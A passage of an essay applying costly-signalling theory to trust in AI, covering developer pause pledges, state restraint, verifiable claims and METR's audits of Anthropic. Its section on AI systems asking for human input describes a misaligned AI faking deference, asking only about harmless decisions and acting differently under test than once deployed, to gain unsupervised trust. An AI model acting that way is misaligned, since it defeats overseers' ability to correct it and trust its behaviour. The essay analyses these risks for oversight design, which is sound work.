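| 3 | 0.3, 1.5 | Both | The developer drops the pledge |
| 12 | 1.2, 6 | Only the careful developer | The developer drops the pledge |
| More than 20 | 2, 10 | Only the careful developer | The developer pauses |

The middle row shows that a pledge can identify careful developers and still not lead to a pause. This problem does not arise in Grafen's model, because his receivers only want to know a quality the sender already has. The public wants to know how careful a developer is, but it also wants the developer to pause when the time comes, and getting it to pause requires a larger penalty.

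The example also assumes that a developer will notice if it crosses the threshold. If the careless developer tests so little that it would notice only one crossing in ten, its chance of having to pause falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Even a binding pledge would then cost it only 1, less than it costs the careful developer.

Anthropic was the most prominent company with commitments of this kind, and in February 2026 it dropped those that would have required it to pause unilaterally. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that the company would rather compete than delay risky systems while others continue. A critic quoted in the article said that all AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

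A careful developer could also have Anthropic's reason for withdrawing. If strong rivals raise the cost of a pause from 20 to 60, a binding pledge costs the careful developer 6 in expectation, more than the 5 it gains by being believed. It would then withdraw the pledge if it could, as a careless developer would. The withdrawal therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to bear the cost of leaving, but does not by itself show which kind of developer it is. Anyone who hears a similar pledge from another developer has reason to ask what would make leaving more costly.

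Atlas Daily describes a costlier signal from around the same time. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and called the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal of its own. Anthropic suffered an actual loss, which a company that cared less about these uses would have had less reason to accept. The refusal is evidence of the company's views on weapons and surveillance, but it is little evidence of how safe its systems are.

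A pause might also make warnings more believable. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger and can disclose it to the other. Each suspects the other of exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A laboratory that stopped its own work would be harder to suspect of exaggerating, because it would give up part of its position in the race. Such pauses may be rare because, in the model, fear of losing that position leads the laboratories to set their thresholds for action too high.

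### States that expect to become dominant

Costly signals are harder to make credible between states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who expected such a threat might start a war to prevent it. In their model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains overwhelming power and chooses whether to use it against B.

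Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs can never separate the two types in this model. Suppose a war would cost state A 2 units, and domination is worth 10 units to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would pay up to 2 units to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 12, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate, so it will copy any signal that a restrained state would be willing to send. In Grafen's terms, the signal costs both types the same and a high estimate is worth more to the worse sender, so his ratio condition fails. Installment costs fail to separate the types for a similar reason.

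Tying hands does not separate the types in the basic model either, but it can still protect State B. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 10, an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking it. Both types make and keep the promise, so B is safe without knowing which type it faces. The types can separate only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than make the promise, whether it then kept its word or broke it.

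The obstacle is that the penalty for breaking a promise may be too small. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that has outgrown them all. Governments also change, so a signal that truthfully reveals one administration's intentions may not predict those of the next, whereas senders in Grafen's model cannot change their quality. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held by a third party that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. Forfeiture would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and states have little experience with such arrangements.

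The authors are more hopeful about realistic cases. An adversary that doubts whether AI could bring such dominance, or whether the United States would abuse it, needs less reassurance. Several imperfect signals together might then be enough to prevent a war.

### An AI system that asks for human input

For AI systems, the corresponding hidden quality is alignment, the degree to which a system's goals match what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that a system could signal alignment by seeking human input. When a person replaces the system's preferred action with a better one, an aligned system loses little by its own standards because its goals are close to the person's, while a misaligned system loses more. They derive this from Spence's model, in which education is more costly for less productive workers, and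 present it as a speculative idea about future systems that can act strategically.

Suppose that a correction costs an aligned system 1 and a misaligned system 8, and that being trusted is worth 5 to either. If asking for a correction always leads to one, only the aligned system asks. This differential cost makes the request an honest signal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a measure based only on the number of requests would be easy to exploit. A misaligned system could ask about decisions where it already agrees with people, or where a correction would barely affect its goals, and keep quiet about the rest. They suggest that designers look at which actions a system asks about as well as how often it asks.

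The gap also shrinks if people rarely correct the system. If they overrule it only one time in ten, the expected cost of asking falls to 0.1 for the aligned system and 0.8 for the misaligned one, and both ask. People might rarely overrule it because they are busy or do not understand the decision well enough to object. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related point about control. They say a system's behaviour may depend on what it believes people know, because the right to overrule it is of little use to people who lack the information to exercise it.

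Even a large gap in costs may be too small if the benefits differ. A misaligned system may value trust more than an aligned one does, because trust would later let it pursue its own goals without supervision. If trust is worth 20 to it, it will accept a correction that costs 8, just as the aggressive state in Patell and Guest's model accepts any cost that a restrained state would accept. Training could produce the same result more simply. If developers reward systems for asking, a misaligned system may learn to ask regardless of what the correction costs it.

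*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations can remain informative about how a system behaves in use only if they consider that it may understand its circumstances and reason strategically. A system that recognised a test of deference could ask for help throughout the test and stop asking once deployed. People could reduce this risk by choosing themselves which of the system's decisions to examine, at times it cannot predict, but they would then be relying more on inspection than on the system's willingness to ask.

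## The case for evidence that others can check

Unlike a costly signal, inspection can reveal quality even when the display takes little effort. Grafen uses a race as an example of what John Maynard Smith had called a revealing handicap. An unfit runner cannot fake the result, so spectators learn the same thing whether running is exhausting or easy. According to Grafen, even artificial selection could not make a low-quality male appear high-quality under this kind of handicap. With a strategic choice handicap, a low-quality male could fake the display but would be worse off for doing so.

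A receiver that observes the sender's quality q directly sets its estimate p equal to q, whatever signal a the sender chooses. The sender cannot raise the estimate by signalling more, so the ratio w₁/w₂ no longer matters. A fully verified claim about an AI system therefore lies outside Grafen's model. If a regulator can measure how often a system gives dangerous instructions, it does not need to know what the developer sacrificed. Grafen did not write about AI, so this conclusion is an inference from his definitions.

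Most checks are partial in practice. An auditor may be able to confirm a test result but not that the developer supplied the same model it sells. The confirmed part is credible even if the developer sacrificed nothing to claim it. The unconfirmed part is still a signal, and its credibility depends on what a worse developer would lose by sending it.

### The programme for verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways to make more of developers' claims checkable. It points out that passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. This is a weaker standard than Grafen's revealing handicap, which cannot be faked.

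The report makes ten recommendations about institutions, software and hardware. The main institutional one is third-party auditing, which in 2020 still needed research into who would do it and who would pay. Some companies have since adopted it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

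Audit trails, one of the software mechanisms, are records of how people developed and used a system. A regulator could use them to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adopted part of the idea by requiring high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically.

For hardware, Brundage and colleagues asked at least one laboratory to measure in great detail the computing power used by a single project. Anthropic now treats such information as commercially sensitive but shows some of it to evaluators. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR reviewed the company's training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain a recent acceleration in progress. The review helped rule out one explanation, although the public cannot repeat it.

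Miles Brundage later argued for a broader goal. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the US election of November 2024, wants outsiders to have high confidence in four things:

- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let them steal the means to do so.
- Its statements about risks are complete and accurate.
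- Its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate.
- It has no plan to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to respond.

Brundage accepts that full verification may sometimes be too high a standard, partly because the necessary information could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, and regulation could require all companies to disclose the same facts, so that none is put at a disadvantage by disclosing first. Brundage also proposes an international system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. Such rewards would raise the expected penalty for cheating, because a developer that lies would be more likely to be caught.

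### Why poor senders cannot stay hidden

A developer can often decide how much inspectors see. Grafen considers a similar case, in which each male chooses how accurately females can observe his quality. He shows that it is unstable for good males to allow a close look while poor males allow only a vague one in the hope that females overrate them. If better males were always more open, females could ignore their own inaccurate observations and judge each male by his openness alone. Hiding would then reveal that a male was of poor quality, and males would change their behaviour until all of them allowed an equally good look.

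The argument assumes that females see perfectly how open each male is. Grafen guesses that if they misjudged openness too, it could still be correlated with quality. Applied to AI, the argument requires outsiders to know how much a developer has withheld. If a developer shows auditors nine files and outsiders don't know about a tenth, the developer will look completely open.

A simpler example shows how silence can become informative. Three equally common types of developer have systems with safety scores of 20, 50 and 80. Each developer can prove its score or stay silent, and gains one unit for each point of safety customers believe its system has. Customers assume a silent developer's system has the average score of all silent developers' systems.

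| Silent developers | Customers' estimate | Safest silent developer | Its gain if disclosure is free | Its gain if disclosure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50 and 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 and 50 | 35 | 50 | 15 | −5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

If disclosure is free, the developer with a score of 80 discloses first. Customers then lower their estimate for the other two to 35, so the developer with a score of 50 discloses as well. Customers can then infer that the least safe developer has a score of 20, even if it discloses nothing.

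Now suppose disclosure costs 20 because rivals learn trade secrets from it. The safest developer still gains 10 by disclosing. The middle one would get 30 by disclosing, less than the 35 it gets by staying silent. Only the safest discloses, so customers cannot tell the other two apart. In Grafen's model the cost of a signal keeps it honest, but here the proof is already reliable and the cost only discourages developers from giving it.

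The outcome also depends on what customers expect. If they assumed that any silent developer had a score of 20, the middle developer would disclose even if it lost 20 by doing so, because the remaining 30 is better than 20. Both outcomes are stable, so a regulator might obtain more disclosure by treating silence as the worst case. The regulator could also reduce the loss from disclosure. If a trusted auditor kept the secrets and the loss fell to 10, the middle developer would gain 5 by disclosing even when customers took silence to mean 35.

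### What METR could and could not show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how outsiders can check a company's evidence. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

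METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR had access to private information that gave it a different picture from the one Anthropic had given the public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*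 (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have checked this.

The public still had to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Careful and careless developers could both have this reason, so the redactions do not show the hidden evidence was unfavourable. But they prevent outsiders from testing METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

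METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended on it. This partly meets the condition in Grafen's argument, because outsiders know that evidence is missing and roughly how important it is.

An earlier review had weaker protection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. If a developer can veto reviews without anyone knowing, it can publish only the favourable ones. However, METR (2026) published unfavourable findings in May, when it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

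### Warnings that rivals can verify

Checking also matters when two developers have to believe each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that must each decide whether to share their warnings and whether to undertake a costly safety project. They are reluctant to act because they fear falling behind, which the author calls a hysteresis trap.

If a laboratory shares only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, its rival has more reason to distrust everything it shares. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

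To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory gains 10 if its rival believes an exaggerated warning and slows down, but loses 30 if the rival discovers the exaggeration. Exaggerating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. A rival that is about to obtain the same evidence would probably discover any exaggeration, so it can believe the warning before it finishes checking. The prospect of a check therefore deters exaggeration without penalising an honest laboratory.

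People who believe a danger is real may still not act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a limited disaster convinces the competitors that the danger is greater than they thought. This alone does little to slow them, because each still fears that the other will win. They slow down only if the disaster also changes their incentives, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

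### When AI makes signals cheap

AI may strengthen the case for checking because it makes some costly signals easy to produce. *Undermining Mental Proof*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, discusses actions that reveal something about a person's mind because they take mental effort. A detailed apology, for example, suggests that the writer has thought about the harm and values the relationship, but a chatbot can write one in seconds.

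AI's effect on a signal's credibility depends on how it changes each sender's costs. Suppose a signal costs a good sender 4 and a poor sender 12, and being believed is worth 8, so only the good sender signals. If AI lets the poor sender signal for 4 as well, both signal and the signal becomes useless. If AI instead halves both costs, to 2 and 6, both senders still find it worthwhile to signal, because both costs are below 8. The signal would separate them only if being believed were worth between 2 and 6. Signals that AI makes less costly may therefore remain informative only when little is at stake.

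AI can also weaken some kinds of checking. An examiner may test a person's knowledge by asking questions that only someone with that knowledge could answer, but this no longer works if the person can pass the questions to a chatbot.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) measured the effect in hiring and start-up investing. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without access to ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared those judgments with the writers' actual experience. Access to ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike, and it increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%. Evaluators also became 6–9% more interested in costlier information, such as background investigations and market research.

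AI did not always make evaluators less accurate. In the researchers' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, AI boost and random noise. A boost unrelated to expertise acts as extra noise and makes evaluation harder, but pitches become more informative if experts gain much more from AI than non-experts do. This happened among writers from non-English-speaking countries, whom evaluators judged more accurately when the writers had access to ChatGPT. Across all writers, AI helped the less expert slightly more, though this relationship was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

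In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model what happens when workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and they compare three situations.

| What workers can do | Main result in the model |
|---|---|
| Use only their own work | Employers learn everyone's ability, but workers put in excessive effort to prove it |
| Buy AI output | Employers can still learn everyone's ability; less able workers buy output, and the most able may have to work harder than before |
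| Buy AI output and sell their own output elsewhere | If AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort, and workers invest too little in skill |

The most able workers may have to work harder to stand out because less able workers can now submit more. In Grafen's example, too, the best males had to signal more when there were more levels of quality below them. A signal can therefore still rank people by ability even when AI removes the effort that used to build skill.

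Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite evidence suggesting that receivers are already relying less on written work. One study estimated that the link between a cover letter's quality and the chance of an employer replying weakened by half after an AI writing tool became available. Employers gave more weight to work histories. In March 2026 the accountancy body ACCA began moving its remote exams to test centres where available. A supervised exam resembles Grafen's race, because the examiner watches the performance directly.

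These studies concern individuals and written work, so they apply only indirectly to AI developers. AI can more easily help a careless company write a convincing safety report than replace the revenue lost by delaying a product. The argument is therefore strongest against principles, reports and other documents, and weaker against signals that require giving up money or market position.

### What inspection cannot reach

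The main argument for costly signals is that many important claims are about intentions and future conduct. Inspectors can examine a model, its test results and the computers that trained it, but they cannot check whether managers will keep a promise to pause when a rival is about to overtake them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that not all important claims can be verified, and that government oversight is also needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Brundage's later essay adds that a decisive signal may require an organisation to give up flexibility, which some will refuse to do.

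Inspection can still make a commitment more credible by revealing when someone breaks it. If breaking a promise saves a developer 20 and the penalty for being caught is 30, the penalty deters the developer only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Better inspection raises that chance, but someone must impose the penalty.

Even claims about existing systems can be difficult to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards do not depend on judgements that nobody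 else can examine.

When evidence must stay secret, receivers need a checker they can trust, but they may be unable to verify its work. An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This kind of independence removes one reason to mislead the public. An auditor that would lose its reputation over a false report also has a reason to be accurate, but only if someone can eventually discover the error.
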